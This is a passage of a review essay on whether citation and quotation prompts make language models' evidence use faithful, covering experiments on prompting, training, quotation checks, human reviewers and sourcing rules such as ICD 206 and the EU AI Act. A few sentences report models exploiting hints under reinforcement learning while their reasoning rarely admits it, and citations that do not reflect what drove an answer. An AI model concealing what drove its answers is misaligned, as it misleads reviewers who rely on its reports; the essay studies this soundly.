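| New request containing the earlier reasoning, then the passage | 60.1% |
| Reason again from the passage, with the earlier reasoning as notes that may be wrong | 86.6% |

The instruction to check made no useful difference, but changing the procedure made a very large one, even though the question, the earlier reasoning and the passage stayed the same. For two of the three models that answered both ways, much of the benefit of a new request came from putting the passage last. When Li and colleagues put the passage before the earlier reasoning, 60% to 91% of that benefit disappeared.

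A second experiment varied when irrelevant evidence was removed. Qwen3-8B got 35.0% of questions exactly right when the supporting passages were mixed with irrelevant ones. Removing the irrelevant passages after the model had written its reasoning raised this to 39.5%. Removing them before it began to reason raised it to 47.0%, even though the model had the same passages in both cases when it gave its final answer. For two related models, keeping only the last line of the reasoning preserved most of its value, which suggests that the final answer mainly repeats a conclusion the model has already written.

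Li and colleagues' findings favour Anthropic's instruction to extract quotations first over the instruction to look for them after drafting, although the study didn't test quotations. Once a model has reached a conclusion, that conclusion can weaken the influence of evidence it sees later. But the conflicts in the study were artificial and the answers were short facts, so a model that has written several pages of contract analysis may behave differently.

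A prompt's instructions for weighing evidence may matter more than its layout of that evidence. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), arranging the same facts by source instead of listing them made no statistically significant difference to how well two Qwen models took account of reliability. Adding a fixed rule for weighing the evidence did make a difference. This distinction is easy to miss when a single "structured prompt" contains both a layout and a rule, as the framework from Turku does.

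Changing the prompt can occasionally lead a model to use the fact that decides the answer. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a story in which camera lenses are kept in a safe and backdrops in a storage area. When asked where a character would look for a lens, DeepSeek-R1-8B answered "storage area" with the ordinary prompt. With prompts designed to make it express its confidence, its reasoning returned to the sentence about the lenses and it answered "safe". This is one selected example, and the model also wrote far more reasoning, so it shows only that such a change is possible.

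### Whether training does better

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses the same intervention test to compare stronger prompts with training. The model first fills in a structured record, such as a checklist for marking a chemistry answer, and then gives a decision that should follow from the record by a fixed rule. The researchers edit the record and ask for the decision again. If they change a two-point item from true to false, the mark should fall by two.

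The scores below are the share of cases where the decision matched both the model's own record and the edited one. The detailed prompt warned that someone might have edited the record and told the model to prioritize the record over the original material. The strongest prompt told the model to treat the record as the ultimate truth. The last column shows scores for models the researchers trained to prefer responses that follow the edit.

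| Model and task | Standard prompt | Detailed | Strongest | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, marking chemistry | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-3 8B, checking claims | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-3 8B, reading tables | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-3 8B, predicting code output | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, marking chemistry | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
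| Llama-3.1 8B, checking claims | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, reading tables | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, predicting code output | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

The average over the eight rows is 0.28 with both the standard and detailed prompts and 0.27 with the strongest. Training raises it to 0.34, but the trained models still failed the combined test about two-thirds of the time.

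Letting a program calculate the decision worked far better. The model then only had to copy the record into the program's input, and in most cases the edits caused almost no additional failures. This suggests that many of the original failures happened because the model had trouble applying the rule, though larger models predicting code output seem to have worked from the code instead of the record. For a checklist with a fixed scoring rule, a team can avoid the dispute about prompts by having a program do the scoring.

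Training has a clearer advantage in deciding whether the evidence is sufficient. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge each retrieved document, identify any conflicts between them, and then answer with citations or refuse. They compared these models with versions without this training that used Chain-of-Note, a prompting method that has the model write notes on each document before answering. The refusal score is 1 if a model refuses exactly when the documents can't support an answer. The grounding score is the share of claims that have both a citation and a supporting document.

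| Model | Refusal, Chain-of-Note | Refusal, trained | Grounding, Chain-of-Note | Grounding, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

With Chain-of-Note, the models refused none of the 128 questions they should have refused. This also lowers their grounding scores, because answers to those questions can't be properly supported. Shortening the prompt from 1,965 words to 40 barely changed the trained models' behavior, but the untrained models' grounding fell almost to zero. With the long prompt, though, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 for grounding, compared with 0.81 for its trained version. A detailed prompt can apparently match training on grounding, at least for a larger model.

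Grounding measures support, so none of this shows that the trained models used the documents they cited. Some indirect evidence suggests that they did. When Mishra and colleagues supplied correct notes on the documents, every grounding and citation score improved for the trained models, while most of the untrained models' scores got worse.

The effect of training depends on what it rewards. In Khan and Bhuyan's experiment, rewarding correct answers didn't make search agents' citations more faithful. According to Young, Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that when reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, the models' reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

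### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares the common prompting strategies on the same cases while changing the evidence and tracking both the answers and the citations. Gema and colleagues come closest because they instructed the model to attribute its sources, but they planted preferences instead of changing the evidence for a factual answer. Somov and colleagues varied how firmly they instructed the model to follow a record, but didn't ask for citations.

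The traffic records would suit such an experiment. Each model would classify the same records under several prompts: plain chain-of-thought, a fixed layout, a request for evidence before the answer, a request for evidence after it, and a request for an equally long explanation that doesn't mention evidence. The tester would then change the source count, the packet rate or neither, and run each version several times to measure how much the output varies by itself. Where either feature alone would justify the classification, the tester would also have to change both together. The prompt would restrict citations to a fixed list of feature names so that they are easy to count without a judge.

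Suppose there are 100 records, and the results for the source count come out in one of these ways.

| Prompt and outcome | Answers that change with the source count | Explanations that cite the source count |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought alone | 60 | 30 |
| Evidence requirement changes only the reporting | 60 | 80 |
| Evidence requirement also changes the use | 85 | 80 |

In the second row, at least 20 explanations cite a value even though changing it did not change the answer. The prompt increased citation without making the model more sensitive to the evidence. In the third row, 25 more answers depend on the source count than before, and nearly all the citations may be faithful. The totals alone can't confirm that, so the tester would have to compare the two columns record by record.

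A study with 20 questions per prompt could not reliably distinguish these outcomes. If each prompt were tested on different records, the study would need about 350 records per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the first column. Testing every prompt on the same records would usually require fewer. The test needs no access to the model's internals, so a security team could run it on its own records before choosing a prompt.

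## What asking for evidence does to accuracy and coverage

Requiring evidence can reduce a model's accuracy and its coverage, the share of cases in which it gives a valid answer and doesn't abstain. Results on accuracy so far are mixed. The Turku group's structured prompts raised accuracy in attack detection by about a percentage point, while Mehta's instruction to report hints was followed by a large drop. Both studies' prompts changed several things at once, so neither result isolates the effect of requiring a quotation.

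### Two hundred cancer trials

Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work*, came closer to isolating the effect of asking for evidence. They gave three models the titles and abstracts of 200 randomised cancer trials and asked whether each trial accepted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease (cancer that has spread), both or neither. A model could also answer "unclear", which counted as an abstention. One prompt asked only for the label, and the other also asked for a supporting quotation from the abstract on a separate line. Each model processed every abstract three times under each prompt, giving 600 runs per model per prompt.

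A program then checked that each quotation appeared verbatim in the abstract as one unbroken passage, ignoring spacing and surrounding quotation marks. Separately, each of the three models judged whether the quotation supported the label. Each model received only the label and the quotation, so the quotation had to make sense without the rest of the abstract.

Arrows in the table run from the label-only prompt to the prompt with a quotation.

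| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 86.2 → 84.3% | 98.3 → 92.8% | 96.0 → 94.5% |
| Abstentions | 13.8 → 15.7% | 0.2 → 2.2% | 3.8 → 5.5% |
| Output in the wrong format | 0 → 0% | 1.5 → 5.0% | 0.2 → 0% |
| Accuracy, majority of three runs | 78.5 → 77.5% | 93.0 → 91.0% | 78.5 → 72.5% |
| Runs with a verbatim quotation | 83.3% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Judged supported, range over three judges | 73.8–78.8% | 48.0–59.0% | 67.2–73.5% |

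Coverage fell for all three models. GPT-5.2 and Claude abstained slightly more often. Gemini lost 33 runs, 21 of them to badly formatted output and 12 to abstentions. A developer can often fix a formatting failure by asking again, so part of Gemini's loss may be avoidable.

The changes in accuracy for GPT-5.2 and Gemini aren't statistically significant. Claude's correct trials fell from 157 to 145 (p = 0.009), which would still be significant after correcting for testing three models. These figures appear to count abstentions as wrong answers. That would explain GPT-5.2's low score, since it was right about nine times in ten when it answered.

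Claude's loss came mostly from wrong answers, since it abstained only ten more times in 600 runs. Its macro-F1, calculated on answered runs only, also fell, from 0.828 to 0.777. For one label, F1 is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the trials that correctly received the label, FP those that wrongly received it, and FN those that should have received it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average over the four labels. It rose slightly for GPT-5.2 (0.910 to 0.916) and Gemini (0.933 to 0.945).

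### From 600 runs to 425 correct, quoted answers

Claude's results with the quotation prompt break down as follows.

| Stage | Runs left | Runs lost |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 600 | |
| Claude gave an answer | 567 | 33 abstentions |
| The quotation was in the abstract | 547 | 20 altered or invented quotations |
| The label was also correct | 425 | 122 wrong labels |

Someone who trusted every answer with a genuine quotation would have accepted 122 wrong labels out of 547, or 22%. The verbatim check removed few answers and left macro-F1 almost unchanged, at 0.774.

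The judges rejected far more quotations. Windisch and colleagues say the 48.0–78.8% in the table was calculated only from predictions that came with evidence. But all nine percentages behind that range match whole numbers of runs out of 600, and several can't be fractions of the quoted answers alone. The base therefore seems to include abstentions, which had no quotation to judge. If only quoted answers were counted, the share with support would be about 88–93% for GPT-5.2, 71–78% for Claude and 51–63% for Gemini. Genuine but inadequate quotations would then be a modest problem for GPT-5.2 and still a serious one for Gemini, the most accurate of the three.

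Gemini's quotations also varied the most between runs. Windisch and colleagues compared the quotations from two runs by dividing the number of words they shared by the number of distinct words across both. Gemini averaged 0.66, and the other two models averaged about 0.90. An analyst who reruns a case with Gemini may get the same label with different evidence.

### Keeping only the supported answers

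A team can use the judge as a filter, accepting supported answers automatically and sending the rest to people. The table is based on the assumption that the judges' percentages refer to all 600 runs.

| Model | Coverage, all answers | Macro-F1, all answers | Coverage, supported only | Macro-F1, supported only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.3% | 0.916 | 73.8–78.8% | 0.924–0.947 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.8% | 0.945 | 48.0–59.0% | 0.932–0.951 |
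| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.5% | 0.777 | 67.2–73.5% | 0.856–0.917 |

The filter helped Claude a great deal. It discarded more than a third of Gemini's answers with almost no benefit, and the score fell when GPT-5.2 was the judge. Filtering also leaves more abstracts for people to read. Out of 10,000, Claude's label-only prompt would leave about 400, while the most lenient filter would leave about 2,650.

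Part of the gain probably comes from selecting easier cases. In most of the remaining errors, a model had labelled a trial "metastatic only" although it was open to both groups of patients. Such trials are hard to classify, and also hard to quote because one unbroken passage has to cover both groups.

| | Easy abstracts | Hard abstracts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct | 76 (95%) | 10 (50%) | 86 (86%) |
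| Kept by the judge | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| Correct among those kept | 57 (95%) | 2 (50%) | 59 (92%) |

Accuracy rises from 86% to 92% only because the judge keeps more of the easy abstracts. Within each group, it is no more likely to keep right answers than wrong ones. The 36 answers left for people are 75% correct, so the reviewers get a harder set than before.

This still helps a team decide which cases to automate, but it doesn't show that asking for quotations improved any answer. To test that, the team would compare the kept answers with the label-only answers for the same trials, a comparison that Windisch and colleagues don't report. Selection may not be the full explanation. When Gemini and Claude each judged Claude's answers, they kept almost the same number of runs (441 and 439), but macro-F1 was 0.917 with Gemini as judge and 0.856 with Claude, apparently because Gemini was better at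 spotting Claude's mistakes.

### What an abstention means

The correct labels were based on the trials' full texts, but the models saw only abstracts. Two annotators initially disagreed about nine of the 200 trials. In seven of those, the abstract mentioned only metastatic disease, but the full text showed that the trial also accepted patients with localised disease.

A model that answers "metastatic" for such a trial and quotes the abstract accurately is marked wrong, even though its answer is faithful to the abstract. Answering "unclear" lowers coverage, but may be correct because the abstract doesn't settle the matter. Some of the lost coverage may therefore be an improvement. The study can't show how much, because it has no labels for what each abstract supports by itself.

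Abstention also depends on small choices in the prompt. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of programs and models that check whether references are real, rewording the prompt raised a Claude Sonnet model's rate of "uncertain" answers from 2.0% to 8.7%. The quotation requirement changed abstention by less than this in all three models. A coverage figure applies to a particular model and prompt, so a team that changes either should measure coverage again.

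### Three hundred accident reports and a very small model

Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, found a different trade-off, between genuine quotations and a usable format. They had a 1.7-billion-parameter model extract events, hazards, consequences and other items from 300 American accident reports. The model had to quote its evidence and return everything in a fixed machine-readable layout.

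The four prompts differed only in their worked examples. The study calls the last prompt "retrieval-grounded", which could mislead, because the search retrieved the four examples most similar to the report from a pool of 12, not outside evidence about the accident.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Replies that met every format rule | Quotations found word for word | F1 for extracted items |
|---|---|---|---|
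| None | 9.7% | No usable quotations | 3.7% |
| One | 53.3% | 51.8% | 30.8% |
| Four, always the same | 42.7% | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Four, chosen by similarity | 33.3% | 59.5% | 32.3% |

Using similar examples instead of four fixed ones raised the share of verbatim quotations by 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 8.9) and lowered format compliance by 9.3 points (1.3 to 17.0). The difference in F1 was too small to distinguish from zero. The model returned nothing in eight runs with similar examples, which accounts for at most 2.7 points of the drop in compliance.

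Nanyonga and colleagues couldn't isolate the cause because the content and length of the prompts changed together. They also didn't check whether the quotations supported the extracted items. Every prompt required evidence, so the experiment compares ways of getting quotations but can't show whether asking for them lowers accuracy or coverage.

The model is also far smaller than those most organisations would choose. On 35 of the reports, the larger Qwen3-8B met the format rules more often with similar examples than with fixed ones (30 replies against 28), and slightly more of its quotations were verbatim. This subset is too small to show whether a larger model escapes the trade-off. The small model's compliance also rose on the same 35 reports, from 12 replies to 15, even though its results on the full set do show the trade-off.

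### Longer output and stricter formats

Extra output can use up the space a model has for its answer. Fan (2026) tested this on hard mathematics problems in *Capacity, Not Format*. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Another required JSON, a machine-readable format, with fields for the known values, the approach, each checked step and the answer. A third asked for the same content as the JSON fields but in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of the format from the effect of a longer, more demanding instruction.

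| Model | Step by step | Same content in prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku lost accuracy largely because it reached the output limit before finishing. GPT-4o-mini still lost accuracy when Fan allowed four times as much output and no reply was cut short, so the format itself was reducing its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, solved seven fewer of 133 competition problems when answering in JSON.

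*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of using software to enforce it. For six models with downloadable weights, the request alone lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcement lowered them by another 1.6. For three recent commercial models, the request caused no loss on average. One of these was Haiku 4.5, so the result seems to contradict Fan. But Fan used only the hardest problems, a layout with many fields and a limit that cut Haiku off, and these differences probably explain most of the disagreement.

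Neither explanation fits Claude's loss of accuracy on the cancer trials. The required format was only two lines, and Claude made no formatting errors. If Claude wrote the lines in the order the prompt describes, it also gave its label before the quotation took up any space.

### Strict checks and distracting cues

The best-documented drawback of asking for evidence is that models decline to answer, and they can do so very often when a program enforces quotations. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) made two small models try again whenever a citation was invalid, and had them decline after three failed retries. On one set of factual questions, about 40% ended in a refusal. Yet answers with citations often scored higher than those without. On factual biomedical questions, overlap with the reference answers rose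 from 36.7% to 42.2% when the prompt simply asked for citations. This comparison may overstate the benefit of citations, because performance without them was poor. Macro-F1 on biomedical yes/no questions was 38.6% without citations, lower than coin-tossing would usually achieve.

Some quotations that fail an exact-match check are harmless. In *VetScore* (2026), a study of veterinary answers, 80% of GPT-5.4's excerpts matched the source exactly, and 93% matched under a looser rule that allowed ellipses. Of 100 unmatched excerpts used to test an automatic classifier, 37 differed only in formatting, 44 were faithful paraphrases and 19 contained invented text. A check that tolerates ellipses would recover coverage at little risk. Demanding fuller quotations lowers coverage for some models. When Zhang and colleagues asked for quotations covering every point of a claim, more of GPT-5-mini's claims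 were fully supported, but the share with a verbatim quotation fell from 99.1% to 94.7%.

Asking for evidence may also make a model focus on the wrong thing. *OmniTrace* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni, a 7-billion-parameter model, on questions about videos. Asking it to cite a time span after each sentence cut accuracy from 72.3% to 55.3%, and only 31% of the responses cited a valid span. On audio questions, 32 of the 120 responses that contained a time span repeated the example from the instructions. This shows that the model followed a cue in the prompt, but does not establish that the cue caused the wrong answers. Some replies may have been cut off before the answer because they were limited to 512 tokens (short pieces of text).

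*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) proposes a related explanation for research agents: models that cite more spread their attention over too many passages. This explanation has not been tested. It is based on a comparison of different companies' models, which differ in many ways besides the number of citations.

A similar explanation is plausible for Claude on the cancer trials. A model that must produce one quotation may choose a label that a single phrase can support, such as "metastatic", when the right answer is "both". The pattern of errors fits this explanation, but Windisch and colleagues didn't test it. A third prompt could ask for the label and an unrelated line, such as the trial's title. This would keep the two-line format but remove the search for evidence, much like the length control in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*.

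### Separating the answer from the evidence

Fan, and separately Lee and colleagues, recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model reason freely and format the result afterwards. In Fan's experiment, this recovered about 80% of the accuracy Haiku had lost and 87% of what GPT-4o-mini had lost. A team could handle quotations the same way, taking the label from one request and asking for evidence in a second, so that the evidence requirement would not affect the label's accuracy.

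Adding citations after the text is written can also make them less accurate but more complete. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing during and after writing on a set of factual claims. The best method that cited while writing scored 94% for citation correctness but included only 27% of the reference citations. A method that added citations afterwards scored about 75% on both.

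The larger drawback is that the team would be accepting post-rationalization as its normal procedure to protect accuracy. It can avoid this by postponing only the formatting. The model can then still collect quotations and reason from them in free text before a second request has it format the result. None of these studies tested that order on a task like the cancer trials.

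## Whether traceable evidence makes anyone accountable

If a security team blocks the wrong address and a customer loses a day's sales as a result, the customer can trace the decision to a packet rate. As the traffic example showed, though, the packet rate doesn't identify anyone who has to defend the decision.

### What a complaint needs besides a citation

In the blocked customer's case, Bovens' framework requires an actor to give an account of the block to a forum that can test the account and act on it.

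| Condition | In the traffic case | Likely result if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A named decision-maker | The manager who approved automatic blocking | The team blames the model, and its supplier blames the team |
| A kept record | The prompt, model version, input and output | Nobody can establish what the model received |
| A reviewer able to check | An analyst with access to the record, knowledge of networks and enough time | The reviewer approves anything that has a citation |
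| A consequence | The team lifts the block, compensates the customer and corrects the prompt | The same mistake happens the following week |

A prompt can make the reviewer's work easier, but it can't appoint the manager or compensate the customer.

The record includes the prompt and model version because changing either can change the answer and the citation. The team must also keep the input, because a citation to a row of data is useless once the server has overwritten the row. It must keep the original output because the model may answer differently when run again.

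A reviewer who has all of these can still run an intervention test months later by lowering the source count in the saved record and asking the model again. This works only while the same version of the model is available, and a supplier may have withdrawn a rented model by the time the complaint arrives.

Reviewers can be short of time. In the earlier example of 10,000 traffic records, System A flagged 1,080, of which only 90 were attacks. One reviewer checking all 1,080 in an eight-hour day would have less than 27 seconds for each. A citation to a named value could make such a quick check possible, but the reviewer still has to look at the value, and experiments suggest that people often don't.

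### Citations that few people checked

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. They randomly assigned people to see no citations, one or five. The citations led to relevant web pages for some participants and, for others, to pages the system had found for earlier participants' questions.

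People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones did, and five citations raised it no more than one. The system wrote each answer before searching for pages that matched it, so even the relevant pages hadn't contributed to the answers.

Each citation appeared as a number, and participants could hover over it to see the web address. Ding and colleagues counted hovering as checking. Participants hovered over citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), and 114 of the 197 participants who saw citations never did.

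Trust was lower when people checked the citations, but people chose whether to check, so the experiment can't show that checking reduced their trust. They may have checked because they already had doubts, which is how Ding and colleagues interpret the result. Answers with random citations that people had checked had an average trust score of 7.55, close to the 7.73 for answers without citations. This could be because seeing an irrelevant address cancelled the extra trust from having citations, or because people with doubts were more likely to check.

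The tests may also overstate statistical significance, because the comparison of zero, one and five citations treats about 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person supplied ten. The extra trust from random citations had no basis, but the study can't show how much of the trust was misplaced overall because it didn't record whether the answers were right.

### Evidence one click away

People looked at evidence far more often in an experiment that put it inside the task. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which the system had judged wrongly. Participants could either use the verdict or ask for more research. They could also click to open two documents behind each verdict in the same window.

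One group also received an explanation of the verdict, and another received an explanation of the system's uncertainty. A third group saw only the verdict and its percentage certainty restated.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
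| People who opened both documents for every claim | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Decisions in which people reported using the evidence | 71.0% | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Decisions in which people reported using the explanation | 61.4% | 59.5% | 34.4% |

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the system successfully, whatever explanation they received. People did distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones, but all three groups had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence helped. People also accepted about 36% of the wrong verdicts, even though most of them had opened every document.

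The explanations didn't significantly change how often people used the verdicts, but people who received them opened fewer documents. Opening fewer documents saves time if the explanation describes them accurately. The explanations in this study quoted the evidence, and the researchers had edited them for quality. Warren and colleagues warn that an explanation built on selected or out-of-context evidence could be very persuasive, especially if the documents are long.

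The researchers had hidden the documents' origins to avoid bias from familiar names. Participants guessed how reliable the sources were from their format and language, and some treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source. A reviewer who sees an excerpt without its author or publisher may do the same.

In pilot sessions, volunteers asked to decide whether a claim was true often read the documents and ignored the AI, which suggests that reviewers with plenty of time would often do the same. The researchers therefore changed the question and limited reviewers to five minutes per claim. The results describe people judging a system's verdict under time pressure, which is probably close to a security analyst's position.

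### Claims linked to their calculations

In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026), each citation leads to the steps of a calculation. In one example, a chatbot reports that 31.3% of a shop's mobile visitors from South Africa abandoned their purchase between adding an item to the basket and checking out. The panel attached to the figure shows that 67.3% of all these visitors added an item and 36% reached the checkout, so 31.3% is the difference. A reader could easily take it as a share of only those who had added an item, but about 47% of that group left (31.3/67.3).

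Law and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 90 people who worked with data. Participants rated ten claims from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). A third of the participants saw only the claims, a third also saw program code, and a third saw each claim with its panel of steps. All the claims in the first experiment were correct, but four in the second contained planted errors, such as a missing age filter.

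| Average rating | Claims only | With code | With cited steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, correct claims | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Second experiment, correct claims | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Second experiment, incorrect claims | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

Without supporting material, people rated incorrect claims slightly higher than correct ones. With cited steps, they rated correct claims much higher and incorrect ones much lower.

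But the group with cited steps also saw each incorrect claim, and the step that conflicted with it, in red. Participants may simply have accepted this warning, which was always right because the researchers knew where the errors were. A real checking system would miss some errors, and people might trust an unmarked error more than they would without the warnings.

The code is better evidence that showing the steps can help, because it carried no such warning. It lowered the average rating of incorrect claims from 1.63 to 0.03, although 16 of the 30 people who saw it had little or no programming experience. A rating near zero means they were unsure on average, so code alone didn't lead most of them to reject the errors. Testing the panel without red highlighting would show how much the cited steps contribute.

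Detecting errors also lowered people's ratings of the chatbot's reliability. In the second experiment, people with cited steps rated its overall reliability at 0.77, compared with 1.80 for people with code, some of whom had missed the errors. Law and colleagues caution that they measured perceived accuracy and did not test whether anyone made better decisions.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What people could see | What they had to do | Main result |
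|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | A web address, sometimes irrelevant | Move the mouse over a number | Trust rose, but people checked only 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Warren and colleagues | Two documents behind the verdict | Click within the task | 64% opened every document |
| Law and colleagues | The steps of the calculation | Nothing, because the panel was already open | Ratings separated right claims from wrong ones, with help from red highlighting |

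Readers can tell little from a web address about whether an answer is right. Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment would have had to find and read the page to learn more, so the citation mostly served as a sign of quality. In Law and colleagues' experiment, the cited calculation appeared beside the claim and showed the figures that determined whether the claim was correct.

Effort probably explains part of the difference, but the tasks differed too. Warren and colleagues asked people to judge a system's verdicts, whereas Ding and colleagues let participants ask about anything, with nothing at stake. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10–28% of people clicked links to outside sources.

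Adding "cite your sources" to a prompt creates conditions closest to those in Ding and colleagues' experiment, so readers may trust the output more without checking it more. The citations may also be no better than random ones, since Yoo's AI auditor cited evidence about the wrong passage almost as often as evidence about the right one.

A team can prompt a model to put the relevant value or quotation next to each claim, but it also needs software to check that this evidence is genuine and display it where the reviewer is working. The reviewer still has to read the quotation closely, because it may support only part of the claim, as many of the clinical quotations did. The software could also record whether the reviewer opened the evidence before approving the conclusion. This would identify approvals given without opening the evidence, though it wouldn't prove that reviewers who opened it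 had read it.

### Sourcing rules for American intelligence

Intelligence agencies had detailed rules for citations long before language models. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American agencies, sets them out in Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (2015). The directive covers designated types of report that an agency sends to readers outside it.

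An analyst must add a citation whenever the text names a source or whenever a specific part of the analysis "depends on a source". The citation must give enough detail for a reader to retrieve the source, including a page number if there is one. If the source's relevance won't be clear to someone who looks it up, the analyst must explain that relevance in the report. Sources used only as background belong in a separate, optional list, which analysts may not use just to show how much they read.

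ODNI also encourages agencies to summarize their sources' strengths and weaknesses, including which sources matter most and which conflict. Agencies must preserve a copy of any source that may change or disappear, normally for at least a year. But they remove the sourcing before publishing a report, so only readers inside government can check it.

The directive comes close to requiring citation support, because the reader must be able to see why a source is relevant. But a relevant source can still fail to support a claim, and the directive sets out no test for this. Its rule about dependence resembles citation faithfulness, but it applies to the analysis rather than to a model's internal process. Suppose a model attaches a report to a conclusion that it reached from memory. The finished analysis depends on that report if the analyst reads it and bases the judgement on it. If the analyst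 copies the citation without reading the report, readers may wrongly assume that the analysis depends on it.

ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) keeps staff responsible and accountable for analysis that uses AI, and requires that they be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings. Agencies must list their models in a central register, be able to audit their AI systems, and keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable. Where relevant, the systems must let analysts meet the existing sourcing rules. Most of the directive doesn't apply to free public AI tools that agencies use lawfully, unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. A report based on such a tool can still fall under ICD 206.

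A more specific standard, ICS 206-01, covers public and commercial information. According to Federal News Network, ODNI signed it on 2 December 2024, and it includes instructions for citing generative AI. Pangea Research, which publishes guidance for analysts of public information, says the standard treats an AI tool like any other source whose reliability the reader must be able to assess. It adds that the model version, prompt wording and any background instructions can all change the result. An example citation from the software company Babel Street names an invented platform and reproduces the whole prompt, a request for a formal report on Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*.

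Such a citation documents how the analyst obtained the text. A reader still needs the magazine articles to check whether Beijing's history is correct.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. As adopted in 2024, it requires these systems to record events automatically, and the organisations that use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months. It doesn't generally require the logs to contain prompts. Its most detailed rules on what logs must contain cover systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the input that produced a match and identify the people who verified it.

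The Act also requires oversight by people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard it, stop the system, and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that citations could strengthen this tendency.

In many high-risk cases, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act doesn't say the explanation must identify the factors that drove the model's output. A court might decide that a false account of those factors isn't meaningful, but the wording could allow an explanation that gives only the organisation's own grounds.

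Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending regulation. The law firm Cooley reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates.

| Type of high-risk system | New start date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and essential services | 2 December 2027 |
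| Systems built into products that EU safety law covers | 2 August 2028 |

The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from the duties for high-risk systems but depends on the same classification, so its status before December 2027 is less clear. The Act's separate transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. They include marking AI-generated content, which shows readers where a text came from but gives them no evidence for its claims.

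None of these American or European rules expressly requires anyone to show that a model used the source it cited. ICD 206 comes closest to requiring citation support, while the AI Act has no general rule about citations in a system's output.

### Whether checkable sources are enough

An appeal court holds a judge to account by examining the judge's written reasons, and doesn't normally investigate whether the judge settled on the verdict before finding those reasons. Defenders of checkable citations can apply the same standard to AI-assisted analysis. The analyst who adopts a model's conclusion has to defend it, and an analyst who has read the cited source and agrees with it has a genuine reason for the conclusion, however the model reached it.

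This is persuasive when the analyst reads the source. When a reviewer has 27 seconds per record, or checks one citation in ten, the model effectively makes most of the decisions and the analyst only approves them. It then matters what the model relied on, because that determines who gets blocked.

A misleading account of the model's reasons can also lead reviewers to look for errors in the wrong place. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that unfaithful explanations can create unjustified confidence and hide how a model fails.

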